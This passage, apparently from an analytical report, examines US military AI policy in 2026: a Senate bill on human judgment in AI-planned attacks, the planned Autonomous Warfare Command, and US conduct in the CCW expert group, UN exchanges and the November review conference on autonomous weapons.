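- **Human judgment.** The military could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".
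- **Nuclear weapons.** AI could not decide whether to use one.
- **Domestic tracking.** The military could not use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.
- **Testing.** The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into law.

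The bill's clause on human judgment borrows the Pentagon's phrase but applies it more widely. Directive 3000.09 applies the standard to weapons, while the bill would apply it to planning, and therefore to software that proposes buildings to an officer as targets. The bill does not explain what an appropriate level of judgment would be. A commander who glanced at each proposal for two seconds might still claim to have met the standard, but if the bill passed, members of Congress could cite the statute to challenge that claim.

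The nuclear clause, like the statement by Biden and Xi in Lima, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It seems narrower than the order that Trump repealed, which also covered the actions that inform that decision.

The bill would also change what "any lawful use" means. The Pentagon's main argument against Anthropic was that elected government should set the limits, and a limit passed by Congress would meet that condition. The clause on domestic tracking would outlaw some of what Anthropic feared, whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons, would remain stricter than the law, because the bill regulates these weapons but does not prohibit them. Kirsten Gillibrand, the Democratic senator behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference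 by writing the central role of humans into law.

In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The provisions would bind the Pentagon only if the House accepted them and the president signed them. Congress often changes such clauses when the two chambers negotiate a final text, and it is unclear whether these were still in the bill in December.

### Who would oversee weapons under the new command

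Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Planners want to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

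A small team called Project Agincourt is building the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies. West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November describes the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons.

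Creating a new combatant command requires a statute. By the end of December, the planners were to discuss with Congress the command's powers, including "service-like authorities" and the authority to acquire equipment. They wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then give the organisation much of its work before lawmakers had agreed on what it should be.

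The published parts of the plan do not mention who would approve autonomous weapons. Unless the overdue update changes the procedure, the command would need approval from the same three senior officials as the armed services do. If it gains its own power to buy equipment, it may become the main applicant, with a strong interest in quick approval.

That makes the three reviewers' independence more important. If the updated directive made the new commander a reviewer, or let the command approve its own weapons, the organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready. There is no evidence so far that Hegseth plans either change.

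Two smaller changes point towards more central control and faster purchases. In the summer Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval is easier to defend for these weapons than for most others, because Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of them from senior review. Swarms that search for targets have no such exemption, and the new command will presumably want many of them.

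## US diplomacy on military AI after the summit

Less than a month after the A Coruña summit, American diplomats joined talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met from 2 to 6 March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September. These were its last sessions before a review conference in November, when the convention's 128 member states would decide what to do with the text drafted over the previous three years. The Trump administration had told the UN that it would reject any attempt to control AI through the UN, and in June it did not attend a UN meeting on military AI. But it participated fully in the expert group, which cannot adopt anything without American consent.

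### "Good faith human judgement and care"

At the March session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control that would apply from a weapon's design to its use. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

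According to the commentary, American delegates still argue, as they did in 2018, that existing law is sufficient and that people remain accountable for their weapons. They add that a fixed standard would hold American forces back against enemies who ignore it. This second argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña. It is stronger against a binding rule on autonomous weapons, which would restrict a military far more than endorsing Pathways to Action would have.

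The Political Declaration already calls on staff to take "appropriate care". "Good faith" adds little, because it mainly concerns whether a commander is honest and sets no minimum for care. An officer who sincerely trusts the target-list software and approves each proposal after twenty seconds is acting in good faith. The Lieber Institute commentary reports that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about that long on each person whom the Lavender system proposed as a target, although the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The commentary acknowledges advantages in the flexible American standard, but recommends minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter control over high-risk functions.

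### The UN meeting in June

The informal exchanges that resolution 80/58 created took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. They were the first UN gathering on military AI in general. The United States did not attend, as Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

According to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the first session was meant to give delegations a common starting point. It began with an introduction to the resolution and the Secretary-General's report, and experts then described how armed forces use AI. One of their examples was the US Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces find targets in Iran between February and April. No US delegation was present, so nobody from the Pentagon could explain how its officers check the system's proposals.

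Many participants argued that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and make unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Their suggestions included information exchanges, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Participants did not agree on any of these measures, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Most thought further talks would be useful. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

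The American delegation had warned in 2025 that the resolution risked starting down a path towards global governance. The warning had some basis, since one suggestion would have outlawed a system that American forces had just used in a war. But the suggestion failed without the United States having to argue against it. Staying away may hurt the United States more later, because if the exchanges grow into a permanent forum, which Just Security considers possible but difficult, other governments will have set its agenda.

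### The expert group's report

On 3 September, a day and a half before the expert group's mandate ended, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft of the final report. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he had already removed one paragraph because delegations could not agree on its wording. Some would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He did not name the objectors, though the United States avoids "shall" in its own political texts for the same reason.

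South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. In den Bosch deferred the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening.

More deletions followed. According to NV's account of the Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours in a closed session with the cameras off. Each of the two governments had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted passages included:

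- a requirement that systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- a clause that obliged users to take ethical considerations into account;
- a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and the State Department did not respond to its questions. The Post did not separate the American demands from the Russian ones. Austria's delegate confirmed part of its account at a meeting the following week, when he complained of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records his complaint.

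The verification requirement would have ruled out weapons like the loitering munition, which senior officials can approve under Directive 3000.09. Any recent US administration would probably have resisted that requirement.

It is harder to see why the United States would object to "reliable". Reliability is one of the Pentagon's five AI principles, and three months earlier Trump had ordered national security agencies to ensure that their AI was reliable. The United States may accept the standard but object to other governments applying it. An administration can interpret its own order, but after a malfunction other governments could cite an agreed international text to argue that the weapon should never have been in use.

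The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, so the United States accepted it. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" after 30 days of formal meetings. According to his summary, the report affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgment, and lists measures to reduce risks. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon is likely to behave in different circumstances. The United States therefore accepted the word "control" in some form, as Biden's diplomats had in Seoul.

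The report also describes the weapons it covers, which the group had failed to do for a decade. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, and without intervention by a human operating the system. States had disagreed in 2025 over the words "identify" and "lethal", and the report uses the narrower wording on both points. The United States had wanted the narrower wording on "lethal".

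In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari found a problem with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. They would have excluded a military weather station that helps a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase is looser. In a network where different sensors and programs supply a weapon from one moment to the next, any of them might count as part of the weapon, and governments might have to legally review equipment they have never regarded as weaponry.

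This could affect the target-list software. The software stays outside the description as long as an officer approves each strike, but it might become part of an autonomous weapon system if the army connected it directly to a drone swarm that attacks whatever it lists. In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one, so states may well argue about it again.

### The review conference in November

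The United States went into the review conference opposed to binding rules. It wanted five years to develop voluntary guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and wanted to negotiate a protocol, a treaty attached to the convention, based on the agreed elements.

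The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed on Russia. Support for a treaty had grown by then. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The second figure includes states that had made no commitment, so support grew by less than the difference between the two figures.

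Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who favours a treaty, followed the drafting of the new mandate. The table summarises the stages he describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
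| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Løvold blames both governments, but his account of the last hours is mostly about Russia. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, and it objected to the terms "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate". In September, Russia had told the other parties it saw no convincing case for new limits and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It had been blunter in 2023, when a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations prioritized human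 control and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted by Hiebert).

The American role is less clear. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer promised a binding result, which met the main American objection. The United States might have accepted that version if Russia had, but it did not have to decide because Russia was still refusing.

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal form only when the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people.

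The verb matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, used "elaborate" when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle, because it still lets Russia or the United States block a binding protocol in 2028. Even so, Washington did not get everything it wanted, since it has two years instead of five and a binding text is still possible.

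### How far the American position has moved

Opposition to a treaty is the most stable part of American policy. In March 2023, the Biden State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating" one. A Democratic administration would probably also have opposed a binding mandate in November 2026.

The two administrations differ more in what they offered as an alternative. Biden's officials wrote the Political Declaration, recruited endorsers for it and helped to propose draft articles on autonomous weapons. In 2026 the Trump administration asked for five years to develop voluntary guidelines, although the Political Declaration was already a widely supported set of them. The United States had let the meetings on the declaration stop, and the administration did not offer it as a starting point. The request therefore looks more like a way to postpone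 a treaty than a plan for writing guidelines, though the administration may have wanted a text that Biden's officials had not written.

The reported deletions in September support the same conclusion, since a Biden delegation promoting the Political Declaration would have had little reason to delete "reliable". The Lieber Institute commentary, published four months before that session, emphasises continuity. This fairly describes the American arguments about control and existing law, but it fits less well with an effort to remove ordinary safety language from a non-binding text.

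### Votes at the UN in the autumn

In October 2026, 163 states supported the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A year earlier, 156 had voted for the previous resolution in the First Committee. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the 2025 one. The 2026 total shows that this reversal had not led to a wider loss of support, but not how the United States voted that year.

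More countries sided with the United States on civilian AI than on military AI. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a draft that affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and both the United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Doubts about the UN's role in AI are therefore not limited to the Trump administration. However, no NATO ally had joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolution on military AI.

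### Which commitments the administration accepts

The administration does make international commitments on AI. In November it tried to expand Pax Silica, its technology coalition, from supply chains into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted members to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection resembles the sovereignty argument the United States has made at the UN.

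In November, Trump agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This is another commitment, and it is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and it covers even an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November, is voluntary. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), reported that the United States did not sign it. This alone is weak evidence, since only six countries signed.

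The table sets these cases beside the talks on military AI.

| Text or meeting in 2026 | Could it go ahead without the United States? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways to Action, February | Yes | Attended, did not endorse |
| UN informal exchanges, June | Yes | Did not attend |
| Expert group's report, September | No | Joined the consensus after changes |
| Review conference mandate, November | No | Joined the consensus |
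| Wider Pax Silica pact, November | No | Proposed it |
| Agreement with Xi, November | No | Agreed |
| Paris Call, November | Yes | Did not sign |

In these cases the administration accepted the texts that needed its consent and stayed out of the others. By refusing to endorse a REAIM declaration, the United States loses its influence over the wording, but endorsing one would not let it veto what follows.

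Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and some have simpler explanations. Pax Silica serves American industry and places no limits on the armed forces. The Political Declaration, an American text, doesn't fit the pattern. The expert group's report is the most useful comparison with A Coruña, because it is also a non-binding text on the military use of AI, drafted by another government's diplomat. US government lawyers spent many hours changing the report before Washington accepted it. The administration is therefore less likely to have refused Pathways to Action merely because it was an international text on military AI, and more likely to have cared about who controlled the wording and the next steps.

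### The next REAIM summit

The Nairobi summit, planned for April 2027, will come early in the expert group's new mandate, and the outcome in Geneva may add to the summit's work. Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits on AI weapons must now pursue them outside the convention. Those governments could use the summit to look for partners, although a REAIM declaration can't replace a treaty. Hiebert proposes that the middle powers write a code of conduct and rules on accountability without the great powers, and keep them ready until the great powers see their value.

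Using a summit to prepare for a treaty, or feeding its results into a permanent UN forum, would make American endorsement less likely in the short term. Opposition to a treaty is the oldest American objection, and opposition to a permanent UN forum is the newest. The hosts would have a better chance of winning endorsement if they focused on practical work on testing and training, which the Pentagon needs anyway and Trump's June memorandum requires. They could also let American officials comment on the draft months before the ministers arrive.
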